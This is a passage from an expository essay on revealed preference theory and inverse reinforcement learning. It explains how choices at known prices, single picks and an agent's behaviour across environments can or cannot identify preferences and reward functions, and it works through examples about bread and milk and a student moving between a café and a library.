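Sydney Afriat studied finite lists of purchases at known prices, with one bundle observed per budget. In 1967 he proved that a continuous and strictly increasing utility function fits such a list if and only if the list satisfies cyclical consistency, also known as the generalised axiom of revealed preference. This condition concerns loops of purchases in which the shopper could each time have afforded the next bundle, with the first bundle following the last. At each purchase in such a loop, the next bundle must have cost exactly what the shopper spent.

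Transitive indifference is one reason the condition is necessary. If a utility function fits the choices, each bundle in a loop is at least as good as the next, so all of them are equally good. Suppose one of them would have cost less than the shopper spent. The shopper could then have bought that bundle plus a little more of everything, which is better than that bundle and therefore better than the one chosen. This contradicts the assumption that the shopper chose a best bundle.

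To show that the condition is also sufficient, Afriat constructed a utility function from a system of inequalities. Each purchase *i*, of bundle *x*ᵢ at prices *p*ᵢ, gets a utility *v*ᵢ and a positive weight *w*ᵢ, which measures how much utility another unit of money would add. For every two purchases *i* and *j*, these numbers must satisfy

*v*ⱼ ≤ *v*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ − *p*ᵢ·*x*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ is what bundle *j* would have cost at the prices of purchase *i*. A solution exists exactly when the purchases are cyclically consistent.

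Suppose that on Monday a loaf of bread costs 2 and a pint of milk costs 1, and a shopper buys two loaves and five pints for 9. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys seven loaves and three pints for 13. Tuesday's bundle would have cost 17 on Monday, and Monday's would have cost 12 on Tuesday. The inequalities are

- *v*₂ ≤ *v*₁ + 8*w*₁;
- *v*₁ ≤ *v*₂ − *w*₂.

If we set *v*₁ to 0 and both weights to 1, *v*₂ can be any number from 1 to 8. The utility of *b* loaves and *m* pints is then the smaller of 2*b* + *m* − 9 and *v*₂ + *b* + 2*m* − 13. On Monday, the first number is at most 0 for every affordable bundle, and the bundle the shopper bought has a utility of exactly 0. On Tuesday, the second number is at most *v*₂ for every affordable bundle, and the bundle the shopper bought has a utility of exactly *v*₂.

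Utility is not even ordinally unique, because solutions that fit both purchases can rank bundles differently. Five loaves and three pints have a utility of −1 if *v*₂ is 1, which puts them below Monday's bundle, and 4 if *v*₂ is 8, which puts them above it.

Hal Varian showed in 1982 how to bound the preferences that fit such a record. The table compares three bundles with Monday's two loaves and five pints.

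| Bundle | Compared with Monday's bundle |
|---|---|
| 3 loaves, 2 pints | worse |
| 5 loaves, 4 pints | better |
| 5 loaves, 3 pints | undetermined |

The first bundle is worse because it would have cost only 8 on Monday, when the shopper spent 9.

Five loaves and four pints are better than Monday's bundle for a less direct reason. A mixture of 40% of Monday's bundle and 60% of Tuesday's contains five loaves and 3.8 pints. At any prices, this mixture costs at least as much as the cheaper of the two bundles, so five loaves and four pints cost more than that bundle. If the shopper ever bought them, the purchase would reveal that they are better than Monday's bundle or better than Tuesday's. Tuesday's bundle is better than Monday's, so they are better than Monday's in either case. The argument assumes that the shopper would buy five loaves and four pints at some prices, which is true for preferences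 that favour mixtures. Further purchases can narrow the region in which comparisons are undetermined, but a finite number generally won't eliminate it.

### Combining Richter's and Afriat's theorems

Richter's theorem applies to any collection of menus but assumes that the observer sees every acceptable option. For Afriat's theorem, the observer needs to see only one choice from each menu, but the menus must be budget sets. *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2013) presents a framework that contains both theorems.

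They describe the evidence by the set of all choice functions compatible with what the observer saw. Suppose a customer takes *a* from {*a*, *b*}. If the observer knows that the customer would not have accepted *b*, only one choice function is compatible with the evidence. If the observer saw only the pick, two are compatible, one in which only *a* is acceptable and one in which both options are. Richter's theorem covers the case of a single choice function, and Afriat's covers the case in which every choice function that includes the observed picks is possible.

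The framework also includes a dominance relation, which consists of the comparisons the observer takes for granted. For example, one bundle may dominate another if it contains more of every good. If the observer takes nothing for granted, each option dominates only itself, as in Richter's theorem.

Nishimura and colleagues generalise congruence and cyclical consistency to this setting, and show that each guarantees a preference that respects the dominance relation and fits the observed choices in the corresponding sense. An observer can therefore test single choices from shelves, shortlists or laboratory menus, as long as some options dominate others. If there are finitely many menus and the set of options is well behaved, the preference also has a continuous utility function. The preference in their theorem is a weak order, so the result does not extend to intransitive indifference. Like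 the two theorems it combines, it shows that a preference exists but not that it is unique.

### What one pick can settle

Suppose someone picks four loaves and four pints over eight loaves and two pints. If their preference is monotone and transitive, they must prefer five loaves and five pints to seven loaves and one pint. The five-loaf bundle is better than the one they picked, which is at least as good as the one they rejected, which is better than the seven-loaf bundle. By the same reasoning, they must prefer any bundle with more of both goods than the one they picked to any bundle with less of both goods than the one they rejected.

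Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2020), in *Identification of preferences, demand and equilibrium with finite data*, use this argument to show that finitely many picks can reveal a strict preference between two bundles that the observer never offers. Suppose the person prefers *x* to *y*. By continuity, they also prefer a bundle slightly smaller than *x* to one slightly larger than *y*. If the offered pairs come ever closer to every possible pair, the observer will eventually offer such a pair, and the pick from it will show that the person prefers *x* to *y*. In a bounded region, enough picks can settle all but an arbitrarily small share of the comparisons.

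Kübler and colleagues assume transitive preferences, but the argument about loaves and pints also works for any preference that meets Luce's first condition, under which *w* ≻ *x* and *y* ≻ *z* together imply *w* ≻ *z* or *y* ≻ *x*. Let *x* be the bundle that the person picked, *y* the one they left, *w* the five-loaf bundle and *z* the seven-loaf bundle. By monotonicity, *w* ≻ *x* and *y* ≻ *z*. The pick rules out *y* ≻ *x*, so *w* ≻ *z*. Indifference can therefore be intransitive, as long as intervals of utility can represent the preference.

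Quasi-transitivity alone is not enough. Suppose a shopper has two standards, one that values a loaf at ten pints and another that values a pint at ten loaves, and prefers one bundle to another only if it is worth more by both. This preference is complete, continuous, monotone and quasi-transitive. Eight loaves and two pints are worth more than four loaves and four pints by the first standard but less by the second, so the shopper is indifferent and may pick either. The same is true of seven loaves and one pint against five loaves and five pints. The pick from the first pair therefore does not determine the pick from the second, just as the person with two coffees and two teas could prefer one coffee to the other and one tea to the other without ranking any coffee against any tea.

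### From demand to preferences

Market data usually record choices from budgets rather than from pairs. In 1977 Andreu Mas-Colell studied what an observer could learn from a complete demand function, which gives the bundle that a consumer buys at every combination of prices and income. He assumed a transitive, continuous and monotone preference that is also strictly convex, so that the consumer likes mixtures and has a single best bundle in each budget. He also assumed a Lipschitz condition, which limits how quickly the distance between two nearby indifference curves can change along them, so two curves that almost touch in one place cannot be far apart in another.

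Under these assumptions, only one preference generates the demand function. If the consumer prefers *x* to *y*, a chain of purchases leads from *x* to *y*, and the consumer bought each bundle in it when the next one cost less. Each link is a strict preference because each budget has a single best bundle. An observer who has found such a chain therefore needs only the transitivity of strict preference to conclude that *x* is better than *y*. But the proof that a chain always exists, which Kübler and colleagues reproduce, relies on Mas-Colell's uniqueness theorem for fully transitive preferences.

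Nobody observes a complete demand function. In 1978 Mas-Colell considered a growing list of a consumer's purchases, made at prices that eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible price. He proved that, under similar conditions, any preferences that fit the successive lists converge to the consumer's true preference.

*Exact inference from finite market data* (Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis, 2022) shows what an observer can learn from finitely many purchases when preferences are transitive and the utility function is smooth. If the consumer strictly prefers one of two bundles, some finite number of purchases is enough to reveal which one. But that number depends on the bundles, and however many purchases the observer has seen, some strict preference will still be undetermined. Predicting demand is easier, since with enough purchases the observer can predict what the consumer will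 buy at given prices to any desired accuracy.

The Lipschitz condition is harder to justify. Kübler and colleagues (2020) report that their result for demand requires it, although no finite number of purchases can test it, so the observer has to assume that the preference satisfies it.

### Convergence without transitivity

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, prove convergence without assuming transitivity. An experimenter, Alice, offers a subject, Bob, one pair of options after another, and Bob picks one from each pair. Alice draws the pairs from a set of options that comes arbitrarily close to every possible option, and she eventually offers every pair from that set. The paper assumes that Bob's preference is complete and continuous.

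The main assumption is local strictness. Whenever *x* is at least as good as *y*, there must be options *x*′ and *y*′, as close to *x* and *y* as we like, with *x*′ ≻ *y*′. So if two options are equally good, some tiny change must make one strictly better than the other.

Local strictness guarantees that two different preferences eventually lead to different picks, which the proof shows in three steps:

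1. If the preferences of Ann and Bob differ, there are options *x* and *y* such that Ann finds *x* at least as good as *y*, while Bob prefers *y* to *x*.
2. By local strictness, Ann strictly prefers some *x*′ near *x* to some *y*′ near *y*. If these are close enough to *x* and *y*, Bob still prefers *y*′ to *x*′ by continuity.
3. By continuity again, both strict preferences also hold for all options close enough to *x*′ and *y*′. Alice eventually offers a pair of such options, and Ann and Bob pick differently.

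None of these steps combines two comparisons to infer a third, so the proof does not use transitivity of any kind.

But Alice's estimates may not converge even if she can tell two particular preferences apart. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, Bob prefers larger numbers, and Alice never offers 0 itself. After any finite number of pairs, his picks also fit a preference whose utility falls steeply from 1 at 0 to 0 just below the smallest number she has offered, then rises steadily back to 1. As Alice offers smaller numbers, the fall becomes steeper, and these preferences converge to one that is indifferent between 0 and every other number. This limit is not locally strict, and its indifference is intransitive. Chambers and colleagues show that some locally strict preferences can always fit the data while converging to total indifference.

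To prevent this, Alice has to restrict the candidates to a closed class of locally strict preferences. A class is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. If Bob's preference is in the class, any candidates that fit his picks converge to it.

Single picks can identify preferences over bundles of goods in the limit if those preferences rank more of every good strictly higher and satisfy a condition named after the economist Birgit Grodal. The condition requires that if *x* is at least as good as *y*, *y* ≻ *z*, and *z* is at least as good as *w*, then *x* is at least as good as *w*. For complete preferences, this is equivalent to Luce's first condition, because both rule out the loop that these three comparisons would form with *w* ≻ *x*. The identifiable preferences therefore include some with intransitive indifference.

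Grodal's 1974 example shows what such a preference can look like. Bundles lie on ordinary indifference curves, but many of the curves meet at one bundle, which contains half a unit of each of two goods. The consumer is indifferent between that bundle and every other bundle on these curves, but still ranks the curves one above another. If the pairs on offer leave out the meeting point, a transitive preference fits the choices from any finite number of pairs, so an observer who assumed transitivity would never see a choice that contradicted it. The transitive preferences that fit can nevertheless converge to Grodal's intransitive one.

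The curves in this example come together too quickly to satisfy Mas-Colell's Lipschitz condition. Chambers and colleagues suggest such conditions for researchers who want to be sure that the limit is transitive.

Bob may also make mistakes. Chambers and colleagues then choose the preference in the class that contradicts the fewest of his picks. This estimate converges to his true preference if Alice draws the pairs at random and Bob picks the better option more than half the time. The probability of a mistake can vary from pair to pair in any way as long as it stays below one half, so Alice does not have to assume softmax or any other formula. The method does require that Alice almost never draws two options between which Bob is indifferent.

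### From preferences to utility

Continuity also helps ensure that a utility function exists. It rules out the lexicographic preference over bread and milk, because that preference ranks a loaf with milk above the same loaf without it, but reverses the ranking if the first loaf is a crumb smaller. A continuous weak order over bundles of goods always has a continuous utility function. If the observer recovers the whole preference, that function is ordinally unique.

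Cardinal uniqueness requires more structure, which lotteries can provide. People who maximise expected utility rank lotteries by the average utility of their prizes, weighted by probability. Suppose someone ranks prizes *a*, *b* and *c* in that order, and is just willing to give up four percentage points of the chance of *b* for one more point of *a* and three more of *c*. The gain from moving one point from *b* to *a* then equals the loss from moving three points from *b* to *c*, so the utility difference between *a* and *b* must be three times the difference between *b* and *c*.

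The exchange rate is the same at every lottery, so the observer can learn it from a small region. Chambers and colleagues show that choices between lotteries in such a region can identify the preference over all lotteries, and that the estimated utilities of the prizes converge to the true ones once we fix their origin and scale. This structure almost completely makes up for the missing menus, but it requires that indifference be transitive and that people respond to arbitrarily small changes in probability.

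### Regions of indifference

A fixed margin of perception violates local strictness. The person from the previous section, who prefers one sum of money to another exactly when it is larger by more than a dollar, is indifferent between $10 and $10.50. If we change both sums by up to ten cents each, they still differ by at most 70 cents, so this person strictly ranks no nearby pair. This person also violates monotonicity, since they do not prefer $10.50 to $10.

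The shopper with two standards has the same problem for a different reason. This shopper notices every extra loaf and pint, but is indifferent between a bundle of four loaves and four pints and one of eight loaves and two pints, even after a slight change to either. Unlike Luce's drinker, who needs a change in one direction that is large enough to notice, this shopper needs a change large enough to make the two standards agree.

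With regions of indifference, the observer's conclusion depends on how the person breaks ties. Suppose the person with the one-dollar margin always happens to take the larger of two sums that seem equally good. They then choose exactly as someone who always prefers more money would. An observer who allows only monotone preferences will converge to a preference for more money and never find a conflict. But that preference wrongly implies that the person would reject $10 when $10.50 is available.

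If the person instead breaks ties at random, they will sooner or later take $10 over $10.50, which no monotone preference allows. The observer could respond by allowing a margin of any size. If the most the person has ever given up by taking a smaller sum is 97 cents, every margin of 97 cents or more fits the picks, including one so large that the person is indifferent between all the sums on offer. More picks will bring the lower limit closer to a dollar, but they will never give an upper limit if the observer only asks which preferences are compatible with single picks.

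Collecting more data does not solve this, because the problem is what each observation shows. Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that if indifferent pairs occur with positive probability in their statistical model, the data identify the preference only partially. For someone with a one-dollar margin, pairs drawn at random from a range of sums will often be indifferent.

### Monotonicity for shoppers who miss small differences

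Dziewulski replaces monotonicity with an assumption that a person with imperfect perception can satisfy. He assumes that multiplying every quantity in a bundle by some factor λ or more always makes the bundle noticeably better. If λ is 1.1, the person notices and prefers a bundle that is at least 10% larger, but may miss smaller increases. The idea comes from Weber's law.

The shopper's preference is a semiorder represented by a utility function with a margin of 1. This function ranks the bundles as the shopper would if they could perceive every difference. Once the observer fixes λ, purchases can reveal two kinds of comparison. Suppose λ is 1.1 and the shopper buys bundle *x* for 121.

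- **If *y* would have cost 110 or less, *x* has a higher utility.** The shopper could have afforded 1.1 times *y*, which is noticeably better than *y*. Since the shopper chose *x*, its utility is at most 1 below that of the larger bundle, and therefore above that of *y*.
- **If *y* would have cost 100 or less, *x* is noticeably better.** The shopper could have afforded 1.21 times *y*, which is two noticeable steps above *y*. The utility of *x* is at most 1 below that, so it is still more than 1 above the utility of *y*.

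If *y* would have cost 115, the purchase alone reveals neither, but it can still be part of a chain of comparisons. Suppose the shopper buys *x* when *y* would have cost 115 out of 121, and buys *y* when *z* would have cost 100 out of 121. Then *x*'s utility is at most 1 below *y*'s, and *y*'s is more than 1 above *z*'s. So *x* has a higher utility than *z*, although the shopper may not notice the difference between them.

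The observer can reject a value of λ if it implies that a bundle is better than itself. The shopper who violated the weak axiom spent 9 on both Monday and Tuesday, when the other day's bundle would have cost only 6. On each day, the shopper could therefore have afforded 1.5 times the other bundle. These purchases fit a semiorder only if λ is greater than 1.5, because otherwise each bundle would have a higher utility than the other. Dziewulski proves that such a test is exact for any finite list of purchases, and that a computer can carry it out quickly.

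This test does not identify λ, because any value above the smallest one that fits will also fit. Larger values allow fewer inferences. With λ at 1.2, a purchase for 121 would reveal that the chosen bundle has higher utility only than bundles that cost about 101 or less, and that it is noticeably preferred only to those that cost about 84 or less. Even for a given λ, a finite record fits more than one semiorder and more than one utility ranking. Dziewulski recovers the comparisons that all of them share. He also shows that the model depends only on how utility ranks the bundles, so the record does not determine the sizes of utility differences.

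Dziewulski applied the test to the supermarket purchases of 494 households, of which 396 violated the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Among those 396, the median of the smallest λ that fit each household's purchases was about 1.07, so half of them behaved like shoppers who might miss a difference of 7% or less.

*Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index* (Dziewulski, 2018) extends the approach to interval orders, where the margin can vary from bundle to bundle. The smallest λ that fits the choices is the inverse of Afriat's efficiency index, which economists already used to measure inconsistency. The index is the largest fraction by which the observer can multiply every budget so that a utility function fits the choices. For the shopper who reversed their choice between Monday and Tuesday, the index is two thirds, because a budget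 of 6, two thirds of the original 9, is just enough to buy each rejected bundle.

In a study by Choi and colleagues, 1,182 Dutch adults each made 25 choices about how to divide a budget between two risky assets. No increasing utility function fitted the choices of 951 of them. Dziewulski calculated a median λ of 1.075 and a mean of 1.18 across all participants. If λ could vary between decisions, the smallest average λ that fitted the median participant's choices was only 1.005.

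The equivalence with Afriat's index also makes these figures harder to interpret. Economists usually take an index of two thirds to mean that the shopper wasted up to a third of the budget. On Dziewulski's reading, the shopper could not reliably tell two bundles apart unless one was 50% larger. The purchases support both readings equally well, so attributing inconsistent choices to limited perception requires evidence beyond the purchases, such as a direct test of which differences the shopper can detect.

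## Inverse reinforcement learning and its class of reward functions

In the choices discussed so far, what someone picked from one menu did not affect the menus they faced later, but often it does. A driver who joins a motorway cannot turn round until the next exit, so they must choose with later choices in mind. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from behaviour of this kind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, and a computer learns by trial and error to earn as much of it as possible. The inverse problem starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that explains it.

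Economists have studied the same problem since the 1980s as dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and computer scientists developed nearly the same mathematics for different purposes. Economists want to forecast how people would respond to a change, such as a cut in Denmark's high taxes on new cars, which have varied too little for past data to show the effect. Computer scientists mostly want to train machines to do what people do. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

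An observer who only wants to imitate someone in familiar surroundings can copy their behaviour without knowing their reward function. The reward function matters when the surroundings change, because the old behaviour may no longer suit what the person wants.

### Environments as menus

An environment consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. For example, a student spends every hour in either a café or a library, and each hour decides whether to stay or move to the other place.

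A reward function *r*(*s*, *a*) gives the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures patience. A reward *t* hours from now counts γ^*t* times as much as the same reward now. We set γ to 1/2 for the student, so each hour of delay halves how much a reward counts. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

We can treat an environment as a menu whose options are policies. The student has four deterministic policies, because there are two actions in each of two states. An agent on a grid of 100 squares with five actions in each square has about 8 × 10⁶⁹. Watching an agent follow one policy is like seeing one choice from the menu.

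To compare choices from different environments, we need to describe policies by their consequences, because "always leave the café" leads somewhere else if the library is locked. The standard description counts how often a policy takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later occasions. If the student stays in the café forever, the discounted total is two hours in the café. If the student leaves after the first hour and then remains in the library, the total is one hour in each place.

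A policy's total reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. In consumer theory terms, each policy provides a bundle, and the agent's utility is linear in the bundle. Linearity is a much stronger assumption than a weak order, but the observer still cannot identify the reward from a single environment.

### Agents that always choose a best policy

The computer scientists Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the rewards that fit an agent who always follows a best policy. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let *R* be the list of rewards. Let *P* be the table of transition probabilities under the observed policy and *P*ₐ the corresponding table for taking action *a* in every state. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,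 restate the result, the policy is optimal exactly when, for every action *a*,

(*P* − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0,

where *I* is the identity matrix. The term (*I* − γ*P*)⁻¹*R* gives the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from each state by following the policy. The inequality therefore requires that the policy's action always leads to a next state at least as valuable, on average, as the next state after any other action. The current reward does not appear because it is the same for every action.

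Suppose the student always leaves the café and always stays in the library. The inequalities then require only that an hour in the library be worth at least as much as an hour in the café. The rewards for the library and the café could be 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 0, or 0 and 0.

A constant reward satisfies the inequalities in every environment, because it makes all policies equally good. This is the same problem as total indifference in a record of single picks. Amin and Singh show that further observations will never rule out a constant reward for an agent who always chooses a best policy. Further observations also can't determine the reward's unit and zero point, because changing them leaves the same policies best. Amin and Singh regard this part of the ambiguity as superficial. The rest of the ambiguity affects predictions, and it comes from observing the agent in too few environments.

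Many methods deal with the ambiguity by picking one reward function from the identified set. Ng and Russell's rule favours rewards that make the observed actions much better than the alternatives, with a penalty for large rewards. This reflects a preference among explanations rather than evidence about the agent. Amin and Singh tested the rule on simulated agents in mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had 1 and the rest had none. When they used only one environment, the largest error in any square's reward averaged more than 5, even with the best combination of maze and penalty.

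### Softmax policies and the value of each state

If the agent sometimes chooses worse actions, the frequency of each action provides more information. The usual assumption is again softmax, but it now applies to action values, which include the future as well as the immediate reward. The value of an action is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γE[*V*(*s*′)],

where *s*′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, and *V*(*s*) is the value of being in state *s*. If we measure rewards in units of the noise in the agent's choices, the probability of each action is proportional to exp *Q*(*s*, *a*), and *V*(*s*) is the logarithm of the sum of exp *Q*(*s*, *a*) over all actions.

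Economists explain the randomness by assuming that the agent always takes the best action but responds to passing influences that the observer cannot see. Computer scientists assume instead that the agent values varied behaviour for its own sake. Rawat and Rust show that the two models imply the same probabilities, so an observer cannot tell from the behaviour which explanation is right.

As in the static case, the log-odds of two actions equal the difference between their values. But an action can have a high value because it is rewarding in itself or because it leads to a good state, and the log-odds do not separate the two. From the definitions above, the probability π(*a*|*s*) of taking action *a* in state *s* satisfies log π(*a*|*s*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*), and so

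*r*(*s*, *a*) = log π(*a*|*s*) + *V*(*s*) − γE[*V*(*s*′)].

The observer can estimate the probabilities but not the values. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for any assignment of values to states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. With *n* states and *k* actions in each, the reward function consists of *nk* numbers, but the policy provides only *n*(*k* − 1) independent ones because the probabilities in each state sum to one, which leaves one free number for every state.

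The simplest assignment gives every state a value of zero. The reward for each action is then the logarithm of its probability. This reward fits any softmax policy perfectly and implies that the agent has no reason to look ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods make this assumption without stating it.

We can describe the same ambiguity as a change to the reward. Choose any number *h*(*s*) for each state, called its potential, and let

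*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γE[*h*(*s*′)] − *h*(*s*).

At each step, the agent gains the discounted potential of the next state and loses the potential of the current one. These gains and losses cancel over time, leaving each state's value lower by its own potential. The value of every action in a state falls by the same amount, so the choice probabilities do not change. Andrew Ng and colleagues described such changes in 1999 and called them potential-based shaping.

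### Two rewards for the same student

Suppose the student is a softmax chooser whose reward is 1 for every hour in the library and 0 for every hour in the café, whether they then stay or leave. Call this the place reward. If we give the library a potential of 2 and the café a potential of 0, we get a different reward function, the trip reward:

| State and action | Place reward | Trip reward |
|---|---|---|
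| Café, stay | 0 | 0 |
| Café, leave | 0 | 1 |
| Library, stay | 1 | 0 |
| Library, leave | 1 | −1 |

With the trip reward, the student likes setting out from the café and dislikes setting out from the library, but does not care about being in the library. Both rewards still produce the same behaviour. With the place reward, the library is worth 1 more than the café, so leaving the café is worth half a unit more than staying. With the trip reward, leaving the café earns 1 at once, but the café is worth 1 more than the library, which reduces the advantage of leaving to half a unit. In both cases, the student leaves the café 62% of the time and, by the same reasoning, stays in the library 62% of the time.

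Now suppose the library stops admitting people. A student who leaves the café finds the door locked and is back in the café an hour later, while anyone already in the library can stay. The two rewards now predict different behaviour:

| | Place reward | Trip reward |
|---|---|---|
| Library open: leaves the café | 62% | 62% |
| Library open: stays in the library | 62% | 62% |
| Library locked: leaves the café | 50% | 73% |
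| Library locked: stays in the library | 67% | 56% |

With the place reward, leaving the café is now pointless, and leaving the library is a bigger loss because the student cannot return. With the trip reward, the café is now more attractive because the student can enjoy setting out every hour without ever reaching the library.

When the library is locked, the student faces a new menu of policies, and the rewards that fit the old choice predict different choices from it. No amount of data from the open library could have shown the observer which prediction was right. The missing menu in the coffee example creates the same difficulty.

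Part of the problem is that the trip reward depends on the action rather than its outcome. Suppose the student instead earned 1 for arriving in the library from the café. A trip to a locked door would then earn nothing, and the predictions would again match those of the place reward. In general, potentials that depend on where the agent ends up leave behaviour unchanged in every environment. But an observer who allows rewards to depend on outcomes has more to identify. While the library is open, a trip there from the café never ends back at the café, so the data contain no information about the reward for that outcome.

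### Assumptions that fix the reward

An observer can remove the ambiguity by assuming that one action in each state, called an anchor, has a known reward. This is enough because the policy leaves only one number per state undetermined. The economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed in 1993 how to work out the other rewards from the anchors, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar studied the same assumption in 2002.

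Suppose an observer of the student assumes that staying has zero reward in both places. The formula for the reward then gives log π(stay|*s*) = −*V*(*s*)/2, so the observer can calculate the value of each state from the frequency of staying. These values are 1.95 for the café and 0.95 for the library. Substituting them into the formula gives rewards of 1 for leaving the café and −1 for leaving the library, which is exactly the trip reward. If the place reward is the true one, this result is wrong, even though the model fits every observed frequency.

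Another observer might assume that the reward depends only on where the student is. In this environment, this assumption also identifies the reward up to a constant, as the place reward. Both assumptions are consistent with the data, but the first observer predicts that the student will leave the café 73% of the time when the library is locked, while the second predicts 50%.

An anchor is more convincing when it arises naturally from the setting. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people who read fiction in instalments. Readers can abandon a story at any point, and the study assumes that doing so brings no reward then or later. This assumption let the researchers separate a reader's enjoyment of a chapter from their interest in what comes next. Van der Laan and colleagues, also in 2026, relaxed the requirement to know the exact reward of an action. Their observer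 needs to know only a policy whose average reward is zero in every state.

Computer scientists often assume that rewards depend only on the state. In 2018 Fu, Luo and Levine proposed a method that learns a reward and a potential separately, so that only the reward carries over to a new environment. They trained a simulated four-legged robot on examples of walking and then disabled two of its legs. With their method the robot learned to crawl, while a method that did not separate the reward from the potential failed completely. But their proof that the method recovers the true reward requires deterministic transitions as well as a reward that depends only on the state. Rawat and Rust object that economic data rarely meet these conditions, since people's rewards usually depend on what they do as well as on the state.

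Observers can also restrict the reward to a weighted sum of a few known features. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simulated firm that decides how much to invest each period. Observing the firm in two environments did not identify an unrestricted reward, but the same observations identified the reward exactly when they assumed it was a weighted sum of the firm's output, remaining capital and investment.

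### Observing more than one environment

The observer could watch the student when the library is locked instead of assuming an answer. Leaving the café then leads to the same place as staying, so the log-odds of leaving depend only on the immediate rewards. If the student leaves half the time, leaving and staying have the same immediate reward, so leaving must have appealed to the student when the library was open because the library was worth 1 more than the café. With this difference, the observer can calculate all four rewards up to a constant.

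Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are in general enough to identify the reward up to an added constant, if they differ enough that any other change to the reward would alter behaviour in at least one of them. The observer must also know the discount factors and the amount of noise, and the reward must be the same in both environments, even if a different agent acts in each.

Rolland and colleagues turned this condition into a rank test. From the transition probabilities and discount factors, the observer builds a matrix with two columns for each state and computes its rank, the number of linearly independent columns. The observer can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is one less than the number of columns. All 100 pairs of randomly generated environments they tried passed the test. The test also extends to three or more agents.

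The environments can even have the same transitions if the agents differ in patience. Suppose a second student has the same reward as the first but a discount factor of 0.9. With the place reward, this student leaves the café 71% of the time, because the benefits of being in the library come later and a patient student gives them more weight. With the trip reward, the student leaves only 52% of the time, because the pleasure of setting out is immediate and a patient student gives more weight to the less valuable position that follows.

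Two environments that differ only slightly may identify the reward in theory but not in practice. If leaving the café led to a locked door one time in a hundred, the student would leave 62.2% of the time with the place reward and 62.3% with the trip reward. Telling these apart would take hundreds of thousands of observations. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour that relates the possible error in the reward to how much the transitions differ.

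An experimenter who can design the environments needs surprisingly few of them. Amin and Singh consider an agent who always chooses a best policy and whose reward depends only on the state. Their method has two stages:

1. **Find the best and worst states.** The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either remain in its current state or move to the other state in the pair. One environment can contain many pairs at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The worst state can be found in the same way.
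2. **Measure every other state against these two.** The agent can remain in a state or accept a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with some probability and otherwise to the worst. The experimenter adjusts the probability until the agent is nearly indifferent. If this happens at a 30% chance of the best state, the state's reward is 30% of the way from the worst to the best.

For 100 states and an accuracy of one percentage point, this takes about 20 experiments. The gambles measure the differences between rewards, so the rewards are cardinally unique. But the method depends on the agent noticing arbitrarily small differences in probability. An agent with a margin of perception would be indifferent over a range of probabilities, and the search would end somewhere in that range.

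Most experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh also consider one who can only build walls in a maze. If an agent always takes the shortest route to square *x*, the observer cannot tell whether it also values another square *y* on the way. The observer can find out with a second maze, and can use a third to measure how many extra steps to *x* would make the agent prefer *y*. To need fewer experiments, Amin and Singh choose each maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible in the worst case.

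Some ambiguity remains however many agents the observer watches. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward cannot be identified if part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. The student may enjoy sunny days, for example, but this never influences their choices because nothing they do affects the weather.

### Predictions that do not require the true reward

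The sunny days also show that an observer can sometimes make accurate predictions without identifying the reward. As long as the student cannot influence the weather, how much they enjoy it does not affect the accuracy of those predictions.

Predictions about known payments also hold when the transitions stay the same. Suppose the library is open and someone offers the student 1 unit of reward each time they stay in the café. Under both the place reward and the trip reward, the predicted probability that the student stays there rises from 38% to 69%. Adding the same payment to both rewards leaves the difference between them unchanged, and that difference comes from potentials, which do not affect behaviour under these transitions. An observer could therefore predict the effect of the payment, but not the effect of locking the library.

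Rawat and Rust credit Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) with showing more generally that some predictions are the same for every reward that fits. Economists can therefore check whether the rewards in the identified set give different predictions for the policy change they care about, which is better than picking one reward and hoping it is close enough.

Rolland and colleagues show that all the rewards that fit the observed agents lead to the same behaviour in a new environment if and only if observing another agent there would rule out none of those rewards. In one simulation, agents crossed a grid in which the wind pushed them off course. The wind changed independently of their actions, so the researchers could not identify the reward from any number of agents. But after observing four agents, each under a different pattern of winds, the researchers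 could predict behaviour under any other pattern.

These results assume that the observer's model of behaviour is correct. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish ambiguity, where several rewards fit the behaviour, from misspecification, where the assumed relationship between reward and behaviour is wrong. They argue that models of human behaviour will always be misspecified to some degree, and derive conditions for how far each standard model can depart from the truth before it leads to wrong conclusions about the reward. Misspecification matters less for imitating someone than for finding out what they want, because an incorrect reward may still produce the right behaviour.

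More environments reduce ambiguity but do not correct a misspecified model, though they may reveal that something is wrong. Cao and colleagues' theorem about two environments allows that no reward may fit the behaviour in both.

### An agent with two rewards

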